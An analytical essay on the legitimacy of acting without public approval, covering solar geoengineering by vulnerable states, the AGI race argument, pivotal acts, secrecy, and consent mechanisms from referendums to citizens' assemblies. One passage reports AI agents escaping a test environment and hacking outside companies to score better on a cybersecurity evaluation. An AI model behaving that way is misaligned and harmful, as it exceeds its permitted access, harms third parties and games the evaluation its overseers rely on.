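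The Breakthrough Institute essay about a coalition of poor states disputes Smith's facts, arguing that equatorial regions would cool more than the poles and that poor countries would generally gain the most. In an early study it cites, a programme designed to maximise global benefits might have harmed the Sahel region of Africa, but a different programme brought every region closer to its preindustrial temperature and rainfall. Smith's comparison with the note would be much weaker if Oceania could reliably carry out the second programme, although Oceania would still be asking farmers to trust a model.

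Others have suggested that Oceania could cool the planet as an act of civil disobedience, to shame the big emitters into cutting their emissions. Smith compares this with the lunch counter sit-ins in Nashville. The protesters violated the owners' legal right to segregate customers, but that right had little moral weight, whereas farmers have a weighty claim to their rain. People who practise civil disobedience also usually accept punishment, to show they don't think they are above the law. Oceania isn't willing to do so, and no international court could reliably judge it.

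### What a revolution requires

Smith thinks revolution is a better model. He defines it as collective political action that breaks well-justified rules to change fundamental political, economic or social relations. It can be justified when the existing order is unacceptable and nobody can repair it without violating someone's legitimate claims.

He argues that Oceania is in this position because the big emitters dominate it. He uses "dominate" as republicans do, to mean that the emitters have superior power over Oceania and don't have to answer for how they use it. Rich countries can decide whether to protect Oceania, and the island has no global election or climate court to hold them to account.

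The most demanding of Smith's conditions is success, meaning that the cooling must actually make the relation between polluters and their victims less dominating. A high probability of this isn't enough, because the victims have done nothing to forfeit their rights, and an improvement that doesn't happen can't make up for violating those rights. This condition also explains how people can be right to resist a revolution at the time, even if they should stop once it has produced a better order.

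Smith's other conditions are that the revolutionaries commit publicly and sincerely to changing the unjust relations, and that they include the people they expect to hurt. He notes that the French Revolution's early coalition included aristocrats and clergy. A movement run by a secretive cabal would not qualify. Oceania would therefore have to let other vulnerable countries help decide how much to cool the planet and where to release the particles. It would also have to make sacrifices, for example by choosing a milder programme that disrupted rainfall less and spending more on its own sea walls.

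Smith suggests that the programme could shift power to Oceania, which would no longer need to beg for help. It could instead threaten to stop the programme. Stopping would make temperatures jump faster than even rich countries could handle, so the threat would force those countries to cut their emissions. He compares this with mutually assured destruction.

This is the weakest part of the argument. By Smith's own account, poor countries are the least able to adapt, so a sudden jump in temperature would probably hurt them most, and the coalition would be threatening the people it represents. Oceania would also gain power over everyone else's climate, and other countries might have as much trouble holding Oceania to account as Oceania had restraining the emitters. Smith admits that the fairer order he hopes for is speculative and that the revolution might never become justified.

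### Rich states and companies

Suppose the United States released the same particles as Oceania, with the same results. Smith's permission would not cover the United States, because it applies only to those who are dominated. A big emitter that cooled the planet would be imposing a second danger on people to avoid taking responsibility for the first. If it claimed to act on behalf of vulnerable countries, it would be speaking for countries it dominates.

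This leaves a practical problem that Smith's *Who May Geoengineer II* calls the permission-capability asymmetry. The Marshall Islands may have a strong claim to act but lack the money and engineers, while the states and companies with both have the weakest claim. Even a well-meaning rich state would probably favour itself, for instance by choosing the release site that carried the least legal or political risk for it.

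One solution is to help vulnerable countries build their own scientific capacity, but this is slow and may be impossible for the smallest. Another is for a coalition of vulnerable states to delegate the work. They might hire a richer state or a company to cool the planet for them, much as Estonia relies on NATO because it can't defend itself against Russia alone. Smith asks whether the Marshall Islands could control a contractor like SpaceX. He thinks delegation to a private company is unlikely to be legitimate unless the states own part of the organisation doing the work, and he would also want independent audits and money released in stages.

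A start-up such as Stardust Solutions could therefore act as a contractor under its clients' control, but it couldn't appoint itself their champion. An AI company would find Smith's argument even harder to use. It might reasonably fear domination by whoever builds AGI first, but it is one of the few organisations with the power to dominate others, and it is helping to create that danger. Countries with no AI industry could make the argument more sincerely, but they couldn't act on it.

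### The race argument

AI companies more often appeal to a race. The argument usually goes like this:

1. If we don't build AGI, someone else will.
2. It will go better if we build it.
3. Our joining the race won't bring AGI sooner or make it more dangerous.
4. Therefore, we should build it.

The argument can replace a mandate only if it is also true that asking for approval would take so long that the company would lose the race. Otherwise the company could ask for approval while racing.

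The premises depend on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI built by a rival would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and AGI built by the company would carry a 10% risk. If the rival is certain to build AGI, and joining the race gives the company an even chance of getting there first, joining lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. But if there is a 30% chance that nobody would build AGI without the company, staying out carries a risk of only 0.7 × 20% = 14%, so joining makes things slightly worse. And if competition made the rival more careless and raised its risk to 30%, joining would carry a 20% risk, which is no better than staying out even if the rival was certain to build AGI.

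### Whether someone else will build it

There is good evidence that rivals are close behind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stopped, another would probably reach the same point within a year.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, draws a different conclusion from the state of the race. In a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that their two companies were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. A company that can copy a leader within a year might take much longer to make the same progress with no leader to copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing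 the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly doubts that China would push the frontier very far if American companies slowed down.

The first premise can also be true of each company but false of the group. Sharma and Monalisa discuss Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. They observe that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. If five companies each continue because the other four will, each describes its own situation accurately, but together their decisions make the race inevitable.

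### Whether it would go better

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the second premise by arguing that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it. He adds that a responsible company can improve its rivals through a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did is some evidence that this works.

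But almost every company in a race will think it is the responsible one, and the unilateralist's curse gives each of them reason to doubt that. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and thought neither was acting responsibly. Being safer than its rivals may also not make a company safe enough. Mowshowitz thinks the "top" to which Anthropic is racing is still woefully inadequate. If so, other companies could copy all of Anthropic's practices and still cause a disaster.

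### Whether joining speeds up the race

The third premise is the hardest to defend, and Amodei doesn't try to. He says leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

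Amodei could be right that Anthropic's good influence outweighs the acceleration. But nobody can observe how fast and how carefully everyone else would have worked if Anthropic had never existed. The race argument depends on that comparison, and the people making it have a great deal to gain from a favorable answer.

### Calls to slow the race

In July 2026, people working in the AI race began asking for help to slow it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and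 Meta*, 2026).

The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to its text, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asks for the ability to slow development but doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

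Some elected officials wanted the companies to start sooner. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further than the statement, proposing to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, limit the pace of progress across democratic countries, and try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

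In November Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside every frontier company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor. Regulators could also block models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

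These appeals weaken the race as an excuse for acting without approval. If governments could slow everyone down, then people can change the race, and a company that says the race leaves it no choice should be working to end it. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, in Common Dreams, quotes critics who think pacing is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

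### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics share Reason's suspicion that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, a strategy economists call regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks makes this charge against Amodei's November plan. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

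Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would never have to pay for them, but one that caught up with the leaders would. Evaluators should also be independent of the companies they inspect. Both points are good reasons to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules and choose the inspectors.

Sacks also proposed that the companies show their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for a law. Anthropic has done so to some extent. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Competitive pressure could explain the difference, but a sceptic could equally say that Anthropic is cautious only when it gives up little by being so.

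### Handing the decision back

Some people who expect that nobody will slow the race in time have discussed a "pivotal act", a single large action that ends the danger, such as using a safe AGI to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) has argued that a small group may have to do this. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but without one he thinks the job falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe.

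Soares doesn't think this entitles the group to decide what happens next. He thinks it should make the world safe and then hand the larger choices to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. Once the danger was over, people could take as long as they needed to make those choices. He would not let even present-day humanity make its values permanent, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago.

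This is much better than a plan to rule, but the group would still have enormous power in the meantime. It would have to stop other people's projects by force or the threat of it, and it would decide when the danger had passed. Soares is encouraged that the serious alignment researchers he knows all want to avoid controlling the future. Their sincerity is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't verify it, and it might not last if the group succeeded.

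Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that merely planning such an act does harm. Other organisations would distrust a company that meant to shut them down, and rivals who feared an attack would race harder and take more risks. Inside the company, people would feel pressure to use a powerful system quickly, before anyone could stop them.

Critch also argues that even if other AGI projects would eventually cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that the first company to succeed must stop them itself. It could show influential outsiders what its systems can do and help them regulate the technology. Critch accepts that humanity may need ways of disabling dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests changing course through many actions by many people and institutions,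 which takes more coordination but involves less extreme risks.

Soares doubts that committees would do well, and events in 2026 give him some support. The July hacking incident was the kind of vivid demonstration Critch had in mind, yet VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. That is a short time for a legislature, though, and acting alone may not be easier. One reader of Critch's post pointed out that an AGI able to carry out a pivotal act safely might be almost as hard to build as one that was safe in general.

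### Secrecy

A group that plans to act alone will be tempted to hide its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for months because they fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

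He compares AGI projects to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. If the same happens with AGI, secrecy will keep information from the people entitled to object but not from the rivals who supposedly make secrecy necessary.

Kokotajlo once thought that openness would intensify the race and that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He wants companies to publish what their internal systems can do, give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to those systems, and publish their case that they aren't endangering the public. They would still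 keep the models away from terrorists.

Kokotajlo admits that even with openness, the same few people would make the final decisions, though many more could tell them they were wrong. One reader objected that openness could also prompt a government to seize the project and use it for its own ends. That is a real danger, but Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved in a secret project too, without anyone else knowing.

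### Conditions for acting without approval

Urgency can sometimes excuse a group from getting approval first, but only within limits like the hiker's. She may break the door because she would otherwise freeze, but she should knock first, and she can't keep the cabin. Five similar conditions seem to follow from the arguments about Oceania and AGI.

| Condition | What the group must show | Who could check it |
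|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The disaster will happen unless the group acts, and its action will prevent it | Independent experts, with difficulty |
| Last resort | No remaining option would violate fewer people's claims | Governments and critics who can propose alternatives |
| Openness | Outsiders can see the plan, the evidence and the doubts | Anyone who asks for access |
| Reversibility | Of the actions that would work, this is the easiest to undo | Engineers and scientists, in part |
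| Dated handover | Power passes to a named body on a stated date | Nobody, until the date arrives |

A transformative technology is hard to reverse by definition, so an emergency will rarely justify releasing one if something milder would work. For example, people can restart dangerous AI projects after a one-year halt, but they can't undo giving a superintelligence permanent control. Oceania should likewise use the least cooling that would save it and plan how to phase the cooling out.

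Necessity is probably the hardest condition to judge from inside the group, because it depends on what other people would have done. A company sees its own precautions in detail but knows its rivals mostly through rumours and product launches, so it can easily overestimate both their speed and their carelessness. Last resort is also hard to judge from inside, because people who have spent years preparing to act alone may not look very hard for an alternative. A group should let outsiders with no stake in the project judge both conditions.

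The handover is hard to verify because it is a promise about how the group will behave once it has more power than anyone else. Its members may be sincere and still decide, when the date comes, that the world isn't ready. The Roman Republic traditionally limited its emergency dictators to six months, and for centuries they gave up their powers, but Julius Caesar, who had an army behind him, became dictator for life. Before it acts, a group that expects to control a superintelligence should therefore give other people the means to enforce the handover date.

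## Ways of seeking a mandate and what came of them

Most projects aren't emergencies, so the groups behind them usually have time to ask for permission, but they still have to choose whom to ask. The main methods differ in who decides, whether they can say no, and whether the decision is binding.

| Method | Who decides | Can the answer be no? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Yes | Yes, inside one country, until a later law changes it |
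| Referendum | Voters | Yes, if the ballot offers it | Depends on the country's law |
| Election | Voters pick representatives, who decide later | Only indirectly | Winners may legislate but needn't keep their promises |
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot | Only if the organisers ask that question | Rarely, unless a government adopts the result |
| Local agreement | Residents or people who speak for them | Yes, if the group has promised to stay away | It binds the group, but not the state |
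| Company consultation | The company | Hardly ever | No |

### Parliaments and referendums

Legislation is probably the clearest mandate a group can realistically get. Researchers in Newcastle wanted to help women who carry diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Their technique combines the parents' DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria. British law did not allow the technique, which makes a heritable change because daughters pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children. After years of scientific review and public consultation, the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 in February 2015 to permit it under licence. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight babies.

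Origin Genomics and Preventive, the American start-ups that want to edit embryos, are at a much earlier stage, since in 2026 US law still bars them from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Cathy Tie's plan to gather data and then go to Congress follows roughly the British order. But a refusal would bind her company only in America, and a less patient founder could look for a country with looser rules. Stardust Solutions can't get approval from a single parliament, because none has authority over the whole atmosphere. The company has said it would leave deployment to governments, which is better than deciding by itself, but a single willing government could still hire it to cool the whole planet.

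Voters can refuse even a finished project. Austria had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when its government held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to open it. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never ran. A late vote can be more than a formality if those who call it have to obey the result, and in this case it also helped that the plant couldn't be moved abroad.

### The Cambridge review

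In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scientists had ended their self-imposed pause on this research the year before, and the federal government had just issued safety guidelines, but nobody had asked the people who lived nearby. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it.

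The city manager then appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field. A former mayor who ran a heating-oil business chaired it. The members spent more than 100 hours listening to scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines and some extra safeguards, and in February the council made these conditions law.

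The review mattered even though it ended in approval and Harvard got its laboratory. The experiments were on hold while the board met, so the council could have enforced a refusal without further action. The residents also changed the terms of the approval. The review's weakness was that people in neighbouring Somerville had no seat on the board, although an escaped microbe could have spread there.

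### Two balloon projects

Harvard also ran SCoPEx, a plan to study solar geoengineering by releasing a small amount of reflective dust from a balloon and measuring what happened. In June 2021 the researchers planned to test the balloon's equipment over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, without releasing anything. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups asked the researchers to cancel the flight. They objected that nobody had consulted the Saami and that the technology itself was too dangerous to pursue. The project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

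The Saami Council had no legal veto, but its refusal worked because the researchers had set up a committee that could advise against their plans, and then followed its advice. Supporters of the research could fairly complain that a flight that would have endangered almost nobody was stopped by an objection about what might come decades later. They could add that people in hotter countries, who might have wanted the results, had no more say than the Saami had at the start. The researchers could have avoided some of this conflict by going to Kiruna before they booked the flight.

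In April 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Baja California, Mexico, without asking anyone. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent among its reasons. The company moved its launches to the United States, where it had to report them but needed no public approval. It kept selling "cooling credits", and in April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities.

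The university team that sought advice never released any dust, while the start-up that asked nobody released its gas and stayed in business. This is a little discouraging, because anyone planning a third project might conclude that asking is a mistake.

According to Planetary Security Initiative's *Hacking the planet* (2025), solar geoengineering would need decades of steady support, and a backlash against research that nobody had discussed could kill the technology even if it turned out to be useful. The essay finds the same lack of discussion in Britain, where a public research agency approved funding for outdoor trials in spring 2025. The agency is exempt from freedom of information law, and geoengineering had hardly come up in the previous year's general election.

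### Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium, hopes to fight malaria with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a mosquito population because nearly all offspring inherit them. As an early step, it wanted to release sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso.

Individual villagers cannot opt out of a mosquito release. In its guidance, the World Health Organization therefore treats individual consent as inappropriate for such releases and asks for "community authorisation", according to *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021). But researchers had not agreed on what community authorisation meant or who could give it.

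*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project tried to establish who could speak for the village of Bana. Staff studied how the village made decisions and listed people who might represent it. They checked the list with each group in the village, including minorities, and then put it to a meeting of the whole village. The chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council finally signed for Bana. The national biosafety agency issued a separate permit, and on 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes.

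The villagers seem to have learned a good deal. In a 2014 survey, 76% of respondents thought all mosquitoes transmit malaria, and by 2019 only 16% did. In 2017 auditors checked 49 criteria, such as whether vulnerable groups had taken part, and found gaps in the project's analysis of how power relations might affect the decision. However, two members of the audit team came from Target Malaria and only one from outside, and Pare Toe and colleagues also worked on the project.

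In 2025 the team was ready to release another strain, again without a gene drive. By Target Malaria's account, two national agencies and an ethics committee approved the plan, and the villages agreed. The team released the strain on 11 August. On 18 August the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry terminated the whole project. The government also sealed the facilities and ordered the remaining samples destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

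The reasons are unclear. Semafor reported that the government's statement didn't explain the shutdown, while UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* later listed biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) gives some political background. The officers who run the country took power in a 2022 coup, and in June and July 2025 they had revoked the licences of 21 international or foreign-funded organisations. Social media accounts linked to the government had also spread disinformation about the project.

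Opponents dispute that the villages ever agreed freely. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025) alleges in a press release that the project relied on intimidation and false promises. The Centre rejects the technology, and the favourable account comes from people who wanted to use it, so an independent audit would be better evidence than both accounts.

The rulers who halted the project seized power in a coup and have little mandate themselves, so it is hard to see the halt as a nation taking back control from foreign funders. The episode does show that a village's agreement protects the village, at best. It never replaced the state's permission, and it gave the project nothing to appeal to when the government changed its mind.

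A gene drive would make local agreement much harder to define because it is designed to spread. Participants in the workshop that Thizy and colleagues describe suggested one model of agreement for villages where releases happen and a looser one, perhaps through local authorities, for the surrounding area. That might work for a field trial, but it offers little guidance for neighboring countries. Target Malaria hopes to begin gene-drive trials somewhere in Africa by 2030.

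### Public input to Claude's constitution

In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Claude. They used a website to propose rules for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the participants' constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. In tests, the experimental model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less social bias.

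Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution written by its own staff. The consultation therefore changed a detail and perhaps taught researchers something about method. As Lovely complained, participants could only vote against particular rules, not the model itself.

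*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) objects that a company drafting an AI constitution asks everyone else to trust it with political choices. Abiri proposes that the public write the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultation, and that every frontier model in the country then be trained on it. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful, so his aim is partly public acceptance. But the proposal would also give people some authority, because companies would have to use the constitution the public wrote.

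### A council drawn by lot

In June 2026 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed, in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans, chosen at random to be representative of the country, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three model constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check the submissions for serious gaps and risks but would not choose among them.

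A company would have to train its model on one of the three constitutions to win federal contracts. A company that declined could still sell to everyone else. Frazier expects few companies to give up a customer as lucrative as the federal government, and thinks other buyers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

This would bind companies more than the 2023 exercise did, since ignoring the council would cost them money. They could still opt out, a right the public would not have. The arrangement would also let outsiders propose a text that no company had written. But the council would choose among constitutions for models that companies had already decided to build. It could not decide that nobody should build them, so it would not replace the democratic greenlight that Lazar and Pascal want.

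It is also unclear whether 100 people drawn by lot can confer a mandate. Planetary Security Initiative argues that citizens' assemblies can provide one, either to act on geoengineering or not to. Yet the other 340 million Americans would not have chosen the members or given them any instructions. An assembly is good evidence of what people would think after studying a subject, so its approval is a kind of hypothetical consent, inferred from the views of real people. It needs the backing of a legislature or a referendum to have actual authority.

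In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 people and a chairwoman recommended changing what the constitution said about abortion. Parliament put a proposal to the voters, and about 66% of them approved it in May 2018. The assembly helped politicians face a subject they had avoided for years, but the voters made the decision.

### Did the 2026 midterms give anyone a mandate?

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and several of them soon claimed a mandate on AI. Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that some of her colleagues read the result as a mandate to use their new power against the technology industry.

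Hashim (2026) wrote *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in Transformer the morning after the vote. He judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures, but he thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Both can be true, because politicians can gain the power to do something that hardly anyone elected them to do.

Someone who votes mainly about grocery prices can also care a lot about data centres, so two polls that look contradictory can both be right. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites a Republican pollster who found that AI drove the vote of only 1% of people, though the pollster's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in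 which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

Individual races are even harder to interpret. Before the election, the policy expert Blair Levin predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that politicians would decide the revolt against AI was real if Sherrod Brown, a critic of data centres, won in Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas. Both things happened. But Abbott had already frozen new grid connections for data centres in August, so his defeat is weak evidence that voters were punishing him for welcoming them. And in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, Brown would probably have done well whatever he thought of data centres.

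The new Congress has a mandate to legislate on AI, just as it has one to legislate on fishing. Voters authorised it to decide such matters and can vote it out in two years. They did not elect any AI company and cannot vote one out. But voters did not tell Congress what to decide about AI, and they neither approved nor rejected superintelligence, which was not on any ballot.

Congress may not be able to use this authority. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that President Trump can veto bills, that most need 60 votes in the Senate, and that Democrats disagree about what the rules should be. If nothing passes, companies will carry on as before, but they would be wrong to call Congress's inaction permission.

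Local voters gave much more definite answers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres that day, of which 40 went in favour of limits. Five were complete bans, and others were partial bans, six-month moratoriums or zoning rules. Nine were non-binding. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Critics of AGI companies want a similar rule on a larger scale, requiring companies to get public approval before they build.

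However, these votes were about land, power and water. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and cautions against reading them as support for a national ban. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, was also wary of calling them a national mandate, because some places want the investment. The votes also don't always affect existing projects. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects approvals already granted, and that owners of existing data centres may even profit because they will face less new competition.

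### When asking changed the decision

Asking for approval made the most difference where outsiders could stop the project, or where the project had agreed to stop. Cambridge's council had halted the experiments before its board met. Austria's voters could keep a finished plant closed. The SCoPEx team had no legal duty to obey the Saami Council, but it had accepted advice from a committee that took the council's objection seriously. In Britain, the researchers could not have treated patients if Parliament had voted no.

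Where nobody had that power, consultation mostly followed a decision already made. Anthropic was going to train Claude whatever its 1,000 participants thought. Frazier's council would start from the same position, although it could create consequences for ignoring the public. The villages in Burkina Faso could probably have refused the mosquitoes, but they had no way to make the project stay.

These are only a handful of cases, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened, so the pattern may not hold generally. But it suggests asking any group that announces a consultation what it would stop doing if the answer were no. If the group can't name anything, it is seeking advice rather than a mandate.

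The test also shows that most groups have little to lose by asking properly for approval. Cambridge's residents and Britain's Parliament both gave it, with conditions. This should encourage a group that is confident in its case, though AGI companies might reply that they are asking for much more.

### Objections and replies

A common objection to all of these methods is that the people with the most money or the best organisation end up steering the result. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. So even a Congress that regulates AI strictly will include members whom an AI company helped to elect.

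Smaller bodies are vulnerable in a different way, because their members depend on others to teach them about the technology. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials for Frazier's council, and in Bana the project itself did most of the explaining.

The side that spends more doesn't always win, though. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1 on the data-centre measures, and they still lost nearly everywhere. Campaigners have a reason to exaggerate that ratio, but the results are not in doubt. The best protection for a council or a village is probably to let critics of the project brief the members too, as Cambridge did. Worry about capture is hardly a reason for a group to decide alone, since a company's board represents the company's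 interests from the start.

Others object that few people vote in referendums. In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, with about 56% in favour on a turnout of 42%, so fewer than a quarter of eligible voters supported it. But the rest could have voted, which is different from never being asked. An assembly drawn by lot avoids the bias toward people who like voting, but it leaves nearly everyone out. Holding an assembly first and a referendum afterwards, as Ireland did, gets some of the benefit of each.

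Slowness is a more serious problem for AI. Target Malaria started work in Burkina Faso in 2012 and released its first modified mosquitoes in 2019. Cambridge took about seven months, but Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days between models. No city could set up a review board, educate it and write a law in that time. A standing council with trained members might be fast enough, which is perhaps the best argument for Frazier's idea.

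Slow methods also do less harm if the project waits for their results. Patients may suffer from the delay, as they may with any drug trial, but an answer that arrives after the release is useless. The Cambridge researchers waited. AI companies would find this much harder, because each would need to know that its rivals were waiting too.

The hardest objection is that one country or town ends up deciding for others. When Ohio's towns turn data centres away, companies can build them elsewhere, and the Cato Institute mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Make Sunsets moved across the border because of Mexico's prohibition. A council of 100 Americans would choose the values of models that people use in Lagos and Jakarta.

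A town that turns down a data centre leaves every other town free to accept it, and Mexico claimed authority only over launches from its own territory. An acceptance can have much wider effects, since one government that hired Stardust would change the weather for all the others. It therefore seems fair to let a single country keep a project off its own territory, but not to let it approve one that affects the whole planet.

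Even so, nobody can approve one for the whole planet. Planetary Security Initiative suggests several places to start, including the UN Environment Assembly, a global citizens' assembly and the UN Security Council. The Environment Assembly has already failed to agree on geoengineering, and a citizens' assembly could only advise. The Security Council can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and they include the two countries racing hardest to build AGI.
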